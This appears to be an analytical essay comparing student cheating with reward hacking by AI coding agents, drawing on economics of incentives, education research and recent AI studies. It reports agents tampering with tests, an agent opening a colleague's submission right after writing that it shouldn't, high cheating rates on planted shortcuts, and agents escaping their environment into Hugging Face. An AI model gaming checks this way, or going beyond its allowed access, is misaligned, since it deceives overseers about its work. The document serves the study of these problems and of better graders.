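If the agent can read the tests, it might correctly guess what the grader checks 95% of the time (q = 0.95), so guessing earns more reward on average than honest work that succeeds 60% of the time. If the grader considers many aspects of the work and the agent guesses correctly only 30% of the time, honest work earns more. But on a harder task where honest work succeeds 10% of the time, guessing earns more again. q may also rise during training as the agent gets better at guessing.

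Realism helps in this calculation only if it makes the grader harder to guess or honest work more likely to succeed. A real repository with predictable tests does neither. Xiaomi's agents made more restrained repairs when a grading agent compared their attempts, but the repositories were real with or without that comparison, so the improvement came from the change in the grader.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that some coding habits changed significantly when the company made training environments look more like real use, although the model's awareness of the grader fell only modestly at most. Anthropic concluded that something besides grader awareness was partly responsible. The habits were mainly matters of style and presentation, so this is weak evidence about whether realism reduces cheating.

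Realistic prompts could also do harm if the grader remains easy to exploit. The training update makes rewarded behavior more likely in the setting where it occurred. An agent rewarded for cheating on obvious exercises may learn to cheat only on obvious exercises. If it is rewarded for cheating in sessions that look like a real user's work, the cheating may be more likely to carry over to real users.

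## Where students and trained models differ

Students, like agents, can try to guess what the grader will reward or do the work honestly. Economists studied this kind of choice long before language models existed. They usually assume that people have limited effort and put it where it earns the most.

### Effort goes where the rewards are

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models jobs in which an employer can measure only part of the work. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers have limited time and attention, so rewarding the basic skills on the test draws effort away from curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills. If the unmeasured part of a job is essential, the best contract may be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure the rest well. Kentucky instead rewarded test scores, and the model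 predicts the score inflation that followed. Developers who use reinforcement learning can't offer a fixed wage, because an agent that always earns the same reward learns nothing.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a scoring rule can make honest work the best choice. In their example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers, and the teacher sees only the test and homework scores. Studying raises both scores, while each kind of cheating raises only one.

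Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test score and homework score, and an hour of cheating adds 3 points to only one of them. If only the test counts, cheating on it raises the final mark more than studying does. If the test and homework each count for half of the final mark, an hour of studying adds ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2 points to the mark, and an hour of cheating adds ½ × 3 = 1.5. The student then gets the highest mark by spending all the available time studying, even though cheating is the fastest way to raise either score alone.

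Some weighting of the two scores will make studying the best choice if

s₁/c₁ + s₂/c₂ ≥ 1

where s is what an hour of studying adds to a score and c is what an hour of cheating adds. Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33. If cheating added 5 points an hour, the sum would be 0.8 and no weighting would work. The student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each kind of cheating, get the same scores and have 12 minutes left over.

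The next table applies these figures to realistic tasks. It shows how many points an hour of each activity adds to the final mark.

| Assessment | Studying | Cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 2 | 3 | Cheat |
| Test only, with realistic stories in the questions | 2 | 3 | Cheat |
| Test and homework, equally weighted | 2 | 1.5 | Study |
| Test and homework, with realistic materials that make cheating easier (5 points an hour) | 2 | 2.5 | Cheat |
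| The same materials, plus an interview that halves the credit for cheating | 2 | 1.25 | Study |

The stories in the second row change nothing because they do not affect the reward for studying or cheating. The realistic materials in the fourth row matter only because they make cheating more productive. The interview would discourage cheating even without them.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that can either repair code or tamper with the tests. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI and point out that the agent only has to behave as if it were trying to maximise reward, which is roughly what training encourages.

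The values in the table are for a student who cares only about the mark. Holmstrom and Milgrom did not think people cared only about rewards, and assumed that teachers would teach some higher-level thinking even without extra pay. If a student values an hour of learning as much as v points, studying for the test-only course is worth 2 + v, which exceeds 3 when v is more than 1. A realistic task could therefore reduce cheating without a change in grading if it made students value the work more.

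### Purposes beyond the grade

Students who want to learn cheat somewhat less than others. *Academic Cheating, Achievement Orientations, and Culture Values* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined 80 studies with 40,867 participants and found that cheating had a correlation of −0.16 with wanting to learn and 0.09 with wanting to show ability or win approval. Both correlations are weak, and the stronger one accounts for less than 3% of the variation in cheating. An earlier meta-analysis, *Student Motivation and Academic Dishonesty* (Krou, 2019), also linked seeing a task as useful with less dishonesty, which is closer to what advocates of authentic assessment claim. According to *Goals norms attitudes and self efficacy as predictors of academic dishonesty*, the usual explanation is that students who want to learn have less reason to cheat because cheating undermines learning.

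*Under Pressure to Achieve?* (Pulfrey, Vansteenkiste and Michou, 2019) gives better evidence, from two experiments, that a teacher can influence this. In the first, 164 management students had to trace figures without lifting the pencil or retracing a line. Half of the figures were impossible, so any student who claimed to have solved one was cheating. The instructions emphasised either personal improvement or beating classmates, in either a supportive or a controlling tone. With supportive instructions about improvement, 8 of 40 students cheated, compared with 43 of 124 in the other groups. The effect appeared only in the first of two sets of exercises, and the second experiment, with 160 students, found the same pattern. The puzzles were equally artificial for everyone, so the instructions changed the students' purpose without making the task more realistic.

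A realistic task may also give students a new reason to cheat. Zhao and colleagues build on a model by Murdock and Anderman in which students facing a task consider their purpose, whether they can do it and what they stand to lose. Realism may give them a better purpose but make them less confident of succeeding, because realistic tasks are often harder.

Language models may get something like a student's purposes from pretraining, in which they first learn to predict large amounts of mostly human writing. Developers then usually train them on examples of good behaviour. Models do learn what people consider cheating. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks in settings that implied they should do their own work, such as job interviews and competitions. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven designs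 failed, it wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened that submission with its next command.

Knowing the norm did not stop that agent, and *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) reports a similar gap between what models say and what they do. Seven models chose a shortcut in only 1 of 700 workplace dilemmas when answering as themselves. Ozer and Nti then gave five of them coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. The two Claude models never cheated, but GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, even though it had endorsed no shortcuts in the dilemmas.

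Ozer and Nti also tested two influences that criminologists expect to affect people: pressure, such as a threat of shutdown, and a notice that a human auditor would review every change. Neither had a significant effect after statistical correction. Roth and colleagues likewise found that telling agents their existence depended on winning had less effect than expected. But when Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, no agent cheated in any of 280 attempts, including those by two further models. Much of the earlier cheating may therefore have occurred because agents treated the tests as the real goal. In *CheatBench*, agents also cheated at chess much less after a one-sentence change asked them to show their ability against other players instead of beating the best chess programs. Context can thus make a large difference when it clarifies what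 the user wants, but this is not evidence that agents find some work more meaningful.

Earlier training also affects what a model learns from reward. In the number puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to cheat even after seeing examples of it, possibly because of how its developers had trained it. Examples also affected how models cheated. A Qwen model that had seen them rewrote the test, while a smaller one that learned from reward alone changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined the same exploitable reward with human demonstrations throughout training and found very little reward hacking, even though 10% of the demonstrations showed cheating. The model was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward. Like a student's own standards, the demonstrations may have given the model something to follow besides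 the score.

Authentic context is less promising for agents than for students because training can quickly override a model's initial good habits, as it did in Shen's conflict tasks. A student, by contrast, can stay interested in a subject even if grading doesn't reward that interest. If agents pursue reward mainly in tasks that resemble graded episodes, giving tasks a meaningful purpose may help more in everyday use than in training.

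### A few attempts or many thousands

Suppose a student and an agent would each try a certain shortcut once in 1,000 attempts. Over ten assignments, the student has about a 1% chance of trying it. Over 50,000 training attempts, the agent would try it about 50 times even if training did not change its behavior, and every success makes the next attempt more likely. If a more meaningful task made the shortcut ten times rarer, the student would almost certainly never try it, but the agent would still try it about five times.

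However, training does not amplify every rare shortcut that earns reward. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a grader that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong.

| Wrong answer the grader accepts | Accepted answers that were wrong, after training | Correct answers, after training |
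|---|---|---|
| A different one for each problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| The same one for all 64 problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The network uses the same weights for every problem. If 63 of the 64 problems reject a wrong answer, training on them also makes that answer less likely on the one problem that accepts it. If all 64 accept it, nothing makes it less likely. When the researchers gave each problem its own weights, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer no longer mattered.

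The 16.0% is an average of ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, so it is not clearly higher than the starting rate. With large training steps, even a wrong answer that only one problem accepted became more common. But having more problems accept the same wrong answer led to more cheating at every step size where training was stable.

If coding agents learn in a similar way, they are more likely to learn a trick that works in most environments, such as making the program exit early, than one that works in a single project. Real projects could help because their flaws differ. But if they all keep the published fix in their history, looking it up there works in every project. This is only suggestive, because a network that learns multiplication is very different from a coding agent.

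Authentic context is therefore less promising for agents because of the number of attempts they make. It can still help if it varies enough that no single shortcut works in most tasks.

### Outside help and leftover files

Students often cheat by getting someone else to do the work. A lecturer can't close down essay mills or keep students away from their friends, and a realistic assignment may cost about the same to outsource as an artificial one. Agents more often use what they find in the environment. In *CheatBench*, for example, they could use a file with the coordinates of a photograph they were supposed to locate by eye, or a competitor's finished report. Overall cheating scores for nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. The researchers planted most of the opportunities to cheat, so the scores don't measure how often agents would find them in ordinary work.

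Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as agents receive more tools. The agent has to use each tool correctly and also combine it properly with the others. If every pair of tools interacts, T tools give the grader at least

T + T(T − 1)/2

aspects of the work to check. That is 15 aspects for 5 tools and 210 for 20 tools. A grader with two checks per tool would cover 10 of the 15 aspects, but only 40 of the 210. This assumes that each aspect needs its own check. In practice, one test of whether a finished program works can cover many interactions at once, so coverage need not fall this fast.

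Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer can encourage the intended work by restricting other activities as well as by rewarding the work itself. They expected the tightest restrictions where performance is hardest to measure. For example, an office worker on a fixed wage should have less freedom to do personal business during working hours than a salesperson on commission. By the same logic, developers should restrict file access and permissions most on the tasks that are hardest to grade.

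Training an agent in a full copy of a real workplace is therefore riskier than assigning a student a realistic essay. A copy that includes only carefully selected parts of the workplace could be safer than the essay, because developers control most of the available shortcuts. Their control is incomplete, though, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face went well beyond their intended environment.

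### A teacher who knows the pupil

A teacher who has read a pupil's work all year may notice that an essay is much better than the last one or that the pupil can't discuss it in class. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, the teacher has evidence beyond the essay's score, and a pupil who cheats has to keep all of it consistent. A realistic assignment with drafts and decisions gives the teacher more of this evidence. This advantage depends on small classes and named work. In the secret test at a British university, markers missed nearly all of the AI-written answers.

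An automatic grader usually runs the same checks on every attempt, whichever agent made it. The details of a realistic project affect the reward only if one of the checks uses them. Realistic context is therefore less promising as a way to reduce shortcuts for agents graded by fixed tests than for pupils whose teacher knows them well.

Developers can narrow the gap by using a grader that reads the record of the work and compares attempts, as Xiaomi did. Comparing an attempt with the same agent's other attempts would be similar to a teacher remembering a student's earlier essays, although a habit present in every attempt might look normal.

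### Hidden and changing tests

Keeping part of the assessment secret can also make cheating less rewarding. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people do not generally consider this a robust solution, because the decisions tend to reveal the rules. Secrecy also favours insiders who already know how the system works.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, analyse secrecy as a game between an evaluator and a company that develops AI models. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and the company may know others:

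1. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score the test tasks.
2. The company decides what to train its model for.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the company has no reason to train for anything else. If the evaluator instead draws tasks at random from a private collection, the company does best by preparing for everything it thinks the collection might contain, which can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of. Random drawing works well only if the company's guesses are close to what matters.

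Repeated tests gradually reveal the collection. Suppose that N tasks matter and the evaluator reveals k of them in each of t rounds. The upper limit on the loss from narrow training then grows in proportion to

kt / (kt + N)

With 400 tasks and four revealed per round, the limit reaches 9% of its maximum after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. With one task revealed per round, it would reach only 20% after 100 rounds, but a score based on one task is much less reliable, as Shavelson and colleagues found with pupils.

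The remedy is to keep updating the collection of tests so that it better reflects what matters, using audits and reports from users whose problems the tests failed to predict. In simulations, the loss from narrow training kept growing without these updates but peaked and then declined with them. Updating is slow in practice, though. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known set of AI tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

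The company in this game plans ahead, but a model in training does not need to. Every reward carries some information about the hidden tests, and training may use thousands of attempts in the time between two school exams. A fixed set of hidden tests is therefore likely to protect an exam for longer than it protects a training environment. Real use could help because it supplies new tasks, and complaints about old ones, far faster than a school can write exams. That makes authentic context more promising for agents than for students, provided developers use the complaints to update the grader as well as the tasks.

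### Starting again from a saved copy

Developers who discover that they have rewarded the wrong behavior can go back to a saved copy of the model, whereas a school can change its test but can't undo what its pupils have learned. According to Phan and colleagues, Anthropic undid a training run after its agents began addressing reviewers that their instructions had never mentioned. The agents had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Restoring an earlier copy may work better than correcting the habit, since Shen's penalty was less effective once an agent had learned to break the rules.

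Developers can also record every command and repair the environment before they start again. Li and colleagues found that two corrections that removed the same number of errors from their grader could lead to final accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. Corrections helped most when they targeted wrong answers that the model was already giving to many problems. Developers can look for these answers before training by sampling from a saved copy of the model, whereas Kentucky learned how teachers would exploit its tests only after they had done so.

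These abilities make authentic context much more promising for agents than for students, because developers can find and remove the flaws that come with it. A large, lifelike environment still takes longer to check than a small one. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score on their tests shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

Developers can also train identical saved copies of a model, some on bare tasks and others on realistic ones, and compare the results. Teachers cannot make this comparison with a single student, because the first round of teaching changes what the student brings to the second.
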